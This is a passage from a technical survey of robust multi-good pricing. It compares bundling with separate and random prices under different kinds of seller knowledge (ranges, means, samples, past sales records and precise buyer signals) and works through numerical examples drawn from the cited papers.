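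Even when the goods' values are independent, bundling can guarantee less than selling separately. Suppose two goods each have a mean of 10, with standard deviations of 1 and 40. Separate lotteries guarantee 73 per cent of the first good's value and 14 per cent of the second's, or 44 per cent overall. The bundle has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of about 40, and guarantees 19 per cent. The theorem's bundle guarantee is higher than the worst single good's, but not necessarily higher than the weighted average, so a seller should calculate the guarantees for both bundled and separate sale.

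To prove the matching lower bound, Giannakopoulos and colleagues take any list of quotients σ/μ and choose the means so that the good with the largest quotient accounts for almost all the value. No mechanism can then guarantee much more than the limit for that good alone, even if the seller knows that the values are independent. The bundle figures above show that this limit need not hold when the goods are equally important and their values are independent. It does hold if the goods are identically distributed and the seller cannot rule out that their values are always equal, because the goods could then be equivalent to one larger good.

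### Known ranges and the ratio to Rev(F)

*Multi-Item Screening with a Maximin-Ratio Objective* (Wang, 2024) assumes that the seller knows only the lowest and highest possible value of each good. The benchmark is Rev(F), and the ambiguity set includes distributions that put all probability on a single list of values for the goods. As with one good, the worst case is one of these distributions, so using the full surplus as the benchmark instead would give the same guaranteed ratio.

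Suppose good 1 is worth between 0.01 and 1, and good 2 between 0.5 and 1. A seller who applies the one-good ratio rule to each secures 18 per cent of the first good's value and 59 per cent of the second's. Her worst case is a buyer who values good 1 at 1 and good 2 at 0.5, from whom she collects 32 per cent of the total. Wang's mechanism also sells the goods separately at independent random prices, but chooses both price distributions to secure a share of the *total* value:

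- The price of good 1 lies between 0.139 and 1, with density 0.507/p.
- The price of good 2 is 0.5 with probability 65 per cent, and otherwise lies between 0.5 and 1 with the same density.

The buyer pays 0.507·(max{v₁, 0.139} + v₂) on average, which is always at least 50.7 per cent of the total value. The seller never sells good 1 to a buyer who values it below 0.139, but good 2 always brings in about 0.07 more than 50.7 per cent of its value, which covers the shortfall. A random price for the bundle, whose value lies between 0.51 and 2, would secure 42 per cent. If good 1 might be worth nothing, designing each good's price separately would secure only 20 per cent, while the joint design would still secure 50.7 per cent.

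To prove that no menu does better, Wang lets both values depend on a single number ξ ≥ 1. In the example, good 1 is worth 0.139ξ and good 2 is worth 0.5ξ, each capped at 1. The density of ξ is proportional to (v₁ + v₂)/ξ². Each price the seller might use for a good then adds the same amount to her average share of the total value, so she gains nothing by favouring some prices over others. Bundling can't help because the values rise together, as in the comonotone case of Carroll's theorem.

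In Carroll's model, the seller can price each good without looking at the others. Here she should still sell the goods separately, but she has to set their prices jointly because the total value in the denominator links them. Wang also shows that if the seller instead knows the range of each group's total value, she should sell each group as a bundle at a random price. For some other ambiguity sets, including those where the possible lists of values form a triangle or an ellipsoid, it is best to sell all the goods as one bundle at a random price.

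### Regret when the seller knows only upper limits

If every good might be worthless, no mechanism guarantees a positive ratio, but the seller can still limit her regret. *Robust Multidimensional Pricing* (Koçyiğit, Rujeerapaiboon and Kuhn, 2022) measures regret against the full surplus at each possible list of values. Its ambiguity set contains every distribution within the upper limits on the values, so the worst-case regret is the same when measured against Rev(F), as the opening section showed.

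For one good worth between 0 and 1, the regret rule described earlier draws a price between 1/e and 1 with density 1/p, and its regret is 1/e, or about 0.368. If the random price has density g, the average payment rises at rate v·g(v) as the buyer's value v rises, so regret stays constant if v·g(v) = 1. This condition gives g(p) = 1/p, and the probabilities add up to 1 if prices start at 1/e.

Selling k such goods separately at random prices gives a regret of at most k/e, however their values are correlated, because the regrets on the individual goods add up. No menu can guarantee less, because the goods might all have the same value, which makes them equivalent to one good worth up to k, with a minimum regret of k/e. If the goods have different upper limits u₁, …, u_k, the same argument applies to the case where every value is the same fraction of its limit, and the minimum regret is (u₁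 + … + u_k)/e.

A bundle can match this figure, although it can't improve on it. Two goods worth up to 1 each are together worth up to 2, and a random bundle price between 2/e and 2 with density 1/p also has a regret of 2/e. So minimising regret does not by itself rule out bundling. There is still a good reason to prefer separate prices. A buyer pays on average

max{v₁ − 1/e, 0} + max{v₂ − 1/e, 0}

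under separate prices, and max{v₁ + v₂ − 2/e, 0} for the bundle, which is never more. A buyer who values one good at 0.9 and the other at nothing pays 0.53 under the first rule and 0.16 under the second. If the values are independent and uniform, separate prices earn 0.40 and the bundle earns 0.33.

Koçyiğit and colleagues also allow for supply costs, in which case the comparator includes a good only if its value covers its cost. If a good is worth at most 1 and costs 0.2 to supply, the seller draws its price p at random between 0.49 and 1 with density 1/(p − 0.2), and regret falls to 0.8/e, or about 0.29. If the seller must use fixed prices, pricing each good separately is again optimal. For goods worth up to 1 with no supply cost, she charges 0.5 each, and her regret is 0.5 per good.

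### Adding the means

If the seller also knows the means, the full surplus is the same for every distribution in her ambiguity set. Guaranteed revenue, share of the full surplus and regret against the full surplus then rank all mechanisms in the same order. The same mechanism is therefore optimal by all three measures, and the results of the previous section also apply to ratio and regret.

For example, suppose the seller knows that each good is worth between 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.5. By the upper-limit version of the theorem in *Robustly Optimal Mechanisms for Selling Multiple Goods*, selling each good separately at a random price guarantees the most revenue, 0.187 per good. This is 37 per cent of the full surplus. Regret is 0.313 per good, compared with 0.368 when the seller doesn't know the mean. Knowing the mean doesn't reduce regret if it is 2/e, or about 0.74, because the worst distribution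 for a seller who doesn't know the mean already has that mean.

The best mechanism can differ across the three scores when the comparator is Rev(F), because Rev(F) varies across the ambiguity set. That is why, in the earlier example, Azar and Micali's price of 4.05 guarantees the most revenue, but a price of 5.47 guarantees a larger share of Rev(F).

### How many prices are enough?

The mechanisms above draw prices from a continuous range, which few shops would do. A seller can get much of the benefit from a short list. If a good is worth between 1 and h, and she may use only N prices, she should space them in equal proportions, at 1, h^(1/N), h^(2/N) and so on. Choosing the probabilities so that her worst share is the same just below each price gives

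guaranteed share = 1/(1 + N·(h^(1/N) − 1)),

which approaches 1/(1 + ln h) as N grows. With h = 7.39 and three prices, she charges 1 about half the time, and 1.95 and 3.79 about a quarter of the time each.

A similar calculation works for a known mean and deviation. *Mean-Variance Finite-Menu Pricing* (2026) proves that the best guaranteed revenue from N prices never falls as N rises and converges to that of the fully random mechanism. The table shows how quickly the shares rise in two cases:

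| Number of prices | Worth between 1 and 7.39 | Mean 10, deviation at most 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.5% | 10.6% |
| 2 | 22.5% | 16.5% |
| 3 | 26.0% | 19.3% |
| Unlimited | 33.3% | 27.8% |

All the figures are shares of the full surplus, which is never less than Rev(F), so they also guarantee at least the same shares of Rev(F). Three prices secure 78 per cent of the achievable guarantee in the first case and about 70 per cent in the second. The same shares hold for any number of goods of the same kind, however their values are correlated, if the seller prices each good this way. Wang studies menus of limited size for a single good in *The Power of Simple Menus in Robust Selling Mechanisms* (2023).

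### One price for all three scores

With many independent goods, a seller who uses a fixed bundle price no longer has to choose between maximizing guaranteed revenue, maximizing the ratio to Rev(F) and minimizing regret against Rev(F). *Robust Optimality of Bundling Goods Beyond Finite Variance* proves this for a seller who knows each good's mean μ and mean absolute deviation d. As the number of goods grows, a price close to μ − d/2 per good is the best fixed bundle price under all three criteria. It guarantees a ratio of 1 − d/(2μ), with a regret of d/2 per good.

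In the earlier example, with μ = 1 and d = 0.5, the uninformed seller charges about 0.75 per good. If she charges noticeably more, she may sell almost nothing when the tails are long, while an informed seller still earns about 0.75 per good. If the tails are short, the total value is almost certainly close to 1 per good, so an informed seller charges nearly that much, while the uninformed seller collects 0.75. Charging less would widen this gap. Her ratio is therefore 75 per cent and her regret is 0.25 per good.

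For a single good, the best fixed price is different under each of the three scores, lowest for guaranteed revenue and highest for regret. The result that the scores agree for many goods applies only to fixed bundle prices. It is not known whether some random price or richer menu has a better ratio or lower regret. A single bad distribution cannot settle this question, because the best mechanism for that distribution has no regret against Rev(F).

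## Setting prices from samples or past sales

Earlier sections assumed that the seller knows something about F, such as its mean or range. Cole and Roughgarden (2015), in *The Sample Complexity of Revenue Maximization*, call past data the most obvious source of a distribution and ask how much data a seller needs to earn nearly as much as one who knows F. In this line of work, a sample is one earlier buyer's value, drawn from the same F as the next buyer's. Truthful auctions produce such samples because bidders report their values.

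### One sampled value as the price

A seller with a single sample can post it as her price. In *Revenue maximization with a single sample*, Dhangwatnotai, Roughgarden and Yan (2015) take minimum prices from bids in this way. They show that, for one good and one buyer, the sampled price earns at least half of Rev(F) on average if F is regular.

The proof uses the revenue curve R(z), which gives the revenue from the price that sells with probability z. If the price is drawn from F, its probability of sale is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Average revenue is therefore ∫₀¹ R(z) dz, the area under the curve. The curve peaks at Rev(F). Regularity makes it concave, so it lies on or above the straight lines from its peak to the points z = 0 and z = 1 on the horizontal axis. Those lines and the axis form a triangle with base 1 and height Rev(F), so the area under the curve is at least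 Rev(F)/2.

For a value uniform on [0, 1], R(z) = z − z² and the area under R is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. The best price earns 1/4, so the sampled price earns two thirds of the benchmark.

The bound of one half is tight, because the revenue curve of a regular distribution can come arbitrarily close to a triangle, as *Are Two (Samples) Really Better Than One?* (2018) notes. For example, suppose the value is at least t with probability 1/(t + 1) for every t up to 99, and never exceeds 99. A price of 99 earns 0.99 on average, and a sampled price earns 50.5 per cent of that on average.

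Charging less than the sampled value can raise or lower the seller's revenue, depending on the distribution. With uniform values, charging three quarters of the sample raises her share of the optimal revenue from 67 to 75 per cent. Under the long-tailed distribution just described, the same discount lowers her share to about 46 per cent. Huang, Mansour and Roughgarden (2014), in *Making the Most of Your Samples*, prove that no deterministic rule guarantees more than half for all regular distributions. If F has a monotone hazard rate, which rules out long tails, they show that charging a suitable fraction of the sample guarantees 58.9 per cent, and that no deterministic rule guarantees more than about 68 per cent. *Randomization beats Second Price as a Prior-Independent Auction* (2015) gives a randomised rule that guarantees strictly more than half even without that condition, by sometimes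 raising or lowering the sampled price.

Without regularity, no guarantee is possible. Suppose the good is worth M with probability 1/M and nothing otherwise. A price of M earns 1 on average, but if M is a million, even a seller with 1,000 samples sees only zeros 99.9 per cent of the time and has no way to guess M. Regularity prevents this. If the best price sells very rarely, concavity keeps revenue high at lower prices too, including the price set by an ordinary sample. Many irregular distributions also avoid the problem. In the earlier two-hump example, a sampled price earns 71 per cent of the benchmark.

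### How many samples near-optimal revenue takes

With more samples, the seller can choose the price that would have earned the most from the sampled buyers. If the samples are 9, 6, 5, 2 and 1, a price of 5 sells to three of them and earns 15, more than any other price. With two samples from the uniform distribution, this method earns 75 per cent of the benchmark on average.

One extremely high sample can mislead the method by making a very high price look best. A guarded version ignores prices that only a few of the sampled buyers would have paid. Huang and colleagues calculate how many samples a seller needs to secure a share 1 − ε of the optimal revenue, and prove that no pricing rule can do so with substantially fewer. The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

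| What the seller knows about F | Samples needed | Extra data needed to halve ε |
|---|---|---|
| Monotone hazard rate | 1/ε^1.5 | 2.8 times as much |
| Regular | 1/ε³ | 8 times as much |
| Value between 1 and h | h/ε² | 4 times as much |
| Nothing, but the benchmark price must sell with probability at least δ | 1/(δε²) | 4 times as much |

The last row changes the benchmark instead of restricting F. The new benchmark excludes prices like M in the example above, where sales are too rare for the seller to learn about those prices.

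The first row is surprising because estimating the revenue from one fixed price to within ε takes about 1/ε² samples. The seller can find a nearly optimal price without accurately estimating its revenue. Huang and colleagues explain that the estimation errors for neighbouring prices move together. A batch of low samples makes the best price and similar prices all look worse than they are, so their ranking changes little. Prices far from the best one are easy to rule out because revenue falls quickly on both sides of the peak.

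### Several goods with independent values

If many goods are independent and regular, a seller who knows one earlier buyer's total value can also guarantee half of Rev(F) by posting that total as the bundle price. This follows from the 2026 bundling theorem described earlier, in which an auction of the bundle to two buyers earns at least Rev(F). Each bidder in that auction faces the other's total as a price, so posting one buyer's total to the other earns half as much. For 100 goods with uniform values on [0, 1], the sampled total earns only about 24.2 because half of buyers refuse it. A seller who knows roughly how much totals vary can subtract 7 from the sample and earn about 41, close to the 43.2 from the best bundle price.

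Getting close to Rev(F) itself requires more data. Gonczarowski and Weinberg (2021) proved that if the values are independent and bounded, the number of samples needed to come within ε of Rev(F) grows only polynomially with the number of goods, the upper limit on values and 1/ε. Their result bounds the number of samples but not the computing time, and finding the best menu can be intractable even when F is known.

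Independence helps because the seller can estimate each marginal separately and multiply the estimates. Suppose there are ten goods, each with five possible values no higher than 1. With a million samples, each estimated marginal has about 0.1 per cent of its probability on the wrong values, on average. These errors add up across goods, so the estimated joint distribution has at most about 1 per cent of its probability in the wrong place. No buyer pays more than 10, so the seller misjudges the revenue of any menu by at most about 0.1. The menu that looks best under her estimate therefore earns at least Rev(F) − 0.2. If she estimated the joint distribution without using independence, she would need about 24 billion samples by the same calculation.

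### Turning an estimate into a safe menu

This argument breaks down when values are continuous. If a good is worth 0.99 instead of the estimated 1, the estimate puts all of the probability on the wrong value, and a seller who charges 1 earns nothing. With several goods, a small error can also lose the seller most of the revenue. In the earlier example, three equally likely buyers value two goods at (1, 0), (0, 2) and (3, 3). The best menu offers a half chance of good 1 for 0.50, good 2 for 2 and the pair for 5, and earns 2.50 on average. If every positive value is 0.01 lower than the seller thinks, the first two buyers refuse to buy, the third buys the half chance of good 1 instead of the pair, and average revenue falls to 0.17.

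A 2 per cent discount on every option, like the refund in Carroll's rounding argument, repairs the menu because the most expensive option gets the largest reduction in money terms. The prices become 0.49, 1.96 and 4.90, each buyer chooses the intended option, and revenue is 2.45.

The same device works for any menu. Suppose a buyer with values x would choose an option with probabilities q and price p. The real buyer has slightly different values y, with the differences adding up to at most ε. The seller cuts every price by a fraction η, and the real buyer chooses an option with probabilities q′ and an original price of p′. Each buyer prefers their own choice, and adding the two inequalities gives

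η(p − p′) ≤ (q′ − q)·(y − x) ≤ ε.

The option the real buyer chooses therefore had an original price of at least p − ε/η. With η = √ε, the seller loses at most √ε·(p + 1) on that buyer. This bound is often loose, but it shrinks to zero as the estimate improves.

Brustle, Cai and Daskalakis (2020) built a general method on this kind of robustness. They treat an estimate as good if buyers drawn from it can be paired with real buyers so that the two have nearly the same values in all but a small share of pairs. They prove that a mechanism designed from such an estimate is nearly optimal for every distribution F in the ambiguity set around that estimate, meaning that its regret against Rev(F) is small. The seller's problem then separates into estimating F and designing a menu that tolerates small errors in the estimate. For independent goods, F is easy to estimate, and the method reproduces Gonczarowski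 and Weinberg's result. When there are several bidders, each may still gain slightly from lying about their values.

### Why arbitrary correlation is too much to learn

Dughmi, Han and Nisan proved in 2014 that the number of samples needed can grow exponentially with the number of goods if the values can be arbitrarily correlated.

In one example, a seller has 121 goods and faces 1,771,561 equally common kinds of buyer. Each kind wants its own set of 11 goods, values those goods equally and has no use for the rest. One can choose the sets so that no two share more than five goods. For half of the kinds, picked at random, the set is worth 2, and for the others it is worth 1. A seller who knows F offers each set at its value to the kind that wants it. Another kind's set is worth at most 10/11 to any buyer and costs at least 1, so nobody switches, and the seller collects the full surplus of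 1.50 per buyer on average.

A seller with 10,000 samples has seen at most 0.6 per cent of the kinds. If she knows the list of sets, she knows which goods a buyer of any other kind wants, but that set is equally likely to be worth 1 or 2. No mechanism earns more than 1 in this one-good problem, so her average revenue is barely above 1, about two thirds of Rev(F). Another 10,000 samples would hardly change it.

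The seller can still learn the best bundle price from a moderate sample, because the total value is a single number however the values of the goods are correlated. The best separate prices are just as easy to learn. Here the bundle earns 1, so she quickly learns the best simple mechanism from data, and further data don't help.

Brustle and colleagues study cases between independence and arbitrary correlation, in which each good's value depends directly on only a few others. For example, interest in a film may depend mainly on interest in its two prequels. The number of samples needed then grows polynomially with the number of goods, and exponentially only with the number of values that depend on each other directly. If there are 100 goods with five possible values each, and each good's value depends directly on at most two others, the joint distribution has at most 10,000 free probabilities.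 That is a lot to estimate but feasible for a large retailer, provided it is right that each value depends directly on so few others.

### Learning from past sales

Most shops see only what customers bought at the posted prices, not how much they value the goods. Each purchase gives a lower limit on a value and each refusal an upper limit. Wang gives an example with a single good worth between 0 and 100, where a past price test has shown that at least 60 per cent of customers will pay 40. The seller might assume that 40 per cent of customers value the good at 0, 30 per cent at 40 and 30 per cent at 100. She would then charge 100 and expect to earn 30 per customer. If the true shares are 30, 60 and 10 per cent, she earns only 10. A price of 40 guarantees 24 per customer. No mechanism guarantees more, because the test result is consistent with 60 per cent of customers valuing the good at exactly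 40 and the rest valuing it at nothing.

A seller of several goods could reuse whichever of her past menus earned the most. Rosenthal, who worked on *A Revealed Preference Approach to Multidimensional Screening*, asked in 2022 whether buyers' past choices let the seller guarantee more than that menu earned. Deb shows with two examples that they can.

In the first, the seller has offered two goods separately, at prices of 1 and 2 and later at 4 and 5. Three equally large groups of buyers made the following choices:

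| Group | Bought at prices 1 and 2 | Bought at prices 4 and 5 | Value of good 1 | Value of good 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Both | Good 1 | At least 4 | 2 to 5 |
| B | Good 2 | Good 2 | At most 1 | At least 5 |
| C | Good 1 | Good 1 | At least 4 | At most 2 |

The old menus earned 2 and 4.33 per buyer. Suppose the seller keeps the prices of 4 and 5 but offers the pair for 6. Group A will pay the extra 2 to add good 2 to good 1, but group C will not and buys good 1 alone. Group B still buys good 2 alone. Revenue per buyer is (6 + 5 + 4)/3 = 5, whatever the exact values are. No menu can guarantee more, because every value might be at the bottom of its range, and the full surplus would then be 5.

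The seller can tell from her records of separate sales that a discounted pair is worth adding, although she had never offered a bundle. She doesn't need to track individual customers, since she can infer the same three groups from the total sales of each option at the two sets of prices.

In the second example, the best guarantee requires a lottery. At prices of 1 and 1, everyone bought both goods. At prices of 2 and 3, half of the buyers chose only good 2, so they value good 1 at 1 to 2 and good 2 at 3 or more. The other half chose only good 1, so they value good 1 at 2 or more and good 2 at 1 to 3. The old menus earned 2 and 2.50 per buyer. The best menu without lotteries offers good 1 for 2 and the pair for 4, and guarantees 3. Deb raises this to 3.25 by adding a half chance of good 2 to the cheaper option and charging 2.50 for it. No menu guarantees more, because if the values are exactly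 (1, 3) and (2, 1), letting a quarter of the probability flow from the first type to the second gives an upper limit of 3.25 on Rev(F).

According to Deb, Rosenthal has no general result for this setting, so nobody knows which kinds of sales records call for bundles or lotteries. Chen, Cire and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Free Assortment Pricing with Transaction Data*, study a related problem, in which each past customer chose one product from a range. Each choice limits that customer's possible values to a region with flat boundaries, and the firm sets prices to maximise its worst-case revenue over all these regions.

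Sales records give guarantees as amounts of money, from which a seller may learn little about the guaranteed share of Rev(F). In the first example, nobody in groups A and C ever refused good 1, so the records put no upper limit on their values for it, and Rev(F) could be far above 5. To guarantee a good ratio, a seller therefore needs to have tried some prices that were too high for some buyers.

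### Very precise information about one buyer

Online retailers often have data on each customer, such as earlier purchases or browsing history. *Multidimensional Screening with Precise Seller Information* (Frick, Iijima and Ishii, 2024; published in *Econometrica*, January 2026) studies a seller who observes n independent signals about the buyer's values before choosing a menu. As n grows, she can predict the values more accurately, so her revenue approaches the full surplus. Frick and colleagues measure how quickly this happens under different menus.

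When n is large, the seller's remaining uncertainty about the values is close to a normal distribution. Write λ_i/√n for her standard deviation for good i, and λ/√n for her standard deviation for the total, averaging the λs over possible buyers. The shortfall from the full surplus is then approximately

- λ·√(ln n / n) for the best menu of any kind;
- λ·√(ln n / n) for the best bundle price;
- (λ₁ + … + λ_k)·√(ln n / n) for the best separate prices.

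The model rules out perfectly correlated errors, so the standard deviation of their sum is smaller than the sum of their standard deviations. Bundling therefore eventually beats separate prices, and more complicated menus gain almost nothing over bundling. With any small percentage of extra data, a seller using a bundle price eventually earns more than a seller using the best possible menu without that data.

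A well-informed seller who sets a single price for the bundle can lose revenue by charging less than the buyer would pay or by charging too much and losing the sale. Losing the sale costs her the whole price, and under a normal distribution a small further discount makes that much less likely. She therefore prices about √(ln n) standard deviations below her estimate, and nearly all of her shortfall comes from this discount. Adding single goods or lotteries to the menu mainly helps her earn something from buyers who refuse the bundle, and hardly any do. If she used the extra options to justify a significantly higher bundle price, refusals would rise so sharply that she would lose more than she gained.

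Suppose the seller's estimate for each of two goods is 10, with independent normal errors. The full surplus is 20, and the shortfalls are as follows:

| Standard deviation for each good | Shortfall, separate prices | Shortfall, bundle | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.12 | 3.17 | 1.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.61 | 0.45 | 1.36 |
| 0.01 | 0.075 | 0.054 | 1.38 |

The ratio slowly approaches √2, or 1.41, so separate prices eventually need twice as much data to match the bundle. The bundle's advantage is larger if her errors for the two goods tend to offset each other, but it soon becomes small in money terms. With a standard deviation of 0.1, separate prices collect 97 per cent of the surplus and the bundle collects 98 per cent.

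Frick and colleagues use numerical examples for two goods to argue that their result for very large n is relevant to real sellers, whose information is never that good. In these examples, bundling comes very close to an upper limit on the revenue of any menu while still earning less than 70 per cent of the full surplus. They also show that ordinary purchase records can serve as signals if the seller has seen the buyer accept or refuse many similar products. A record is most informative when the price was close to what the buyer was willing to pay.

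The theorem requires a seller who can set a different price for each customer. A shop that posts one menu for everyone must price against the whole distribution F, however much it knows about each person, so the case for bundling again depends on how values vary across customers. If some goods cost more to supply than the buyer would pay for them, the seller should still offer a single bundle, but leave those goods out.
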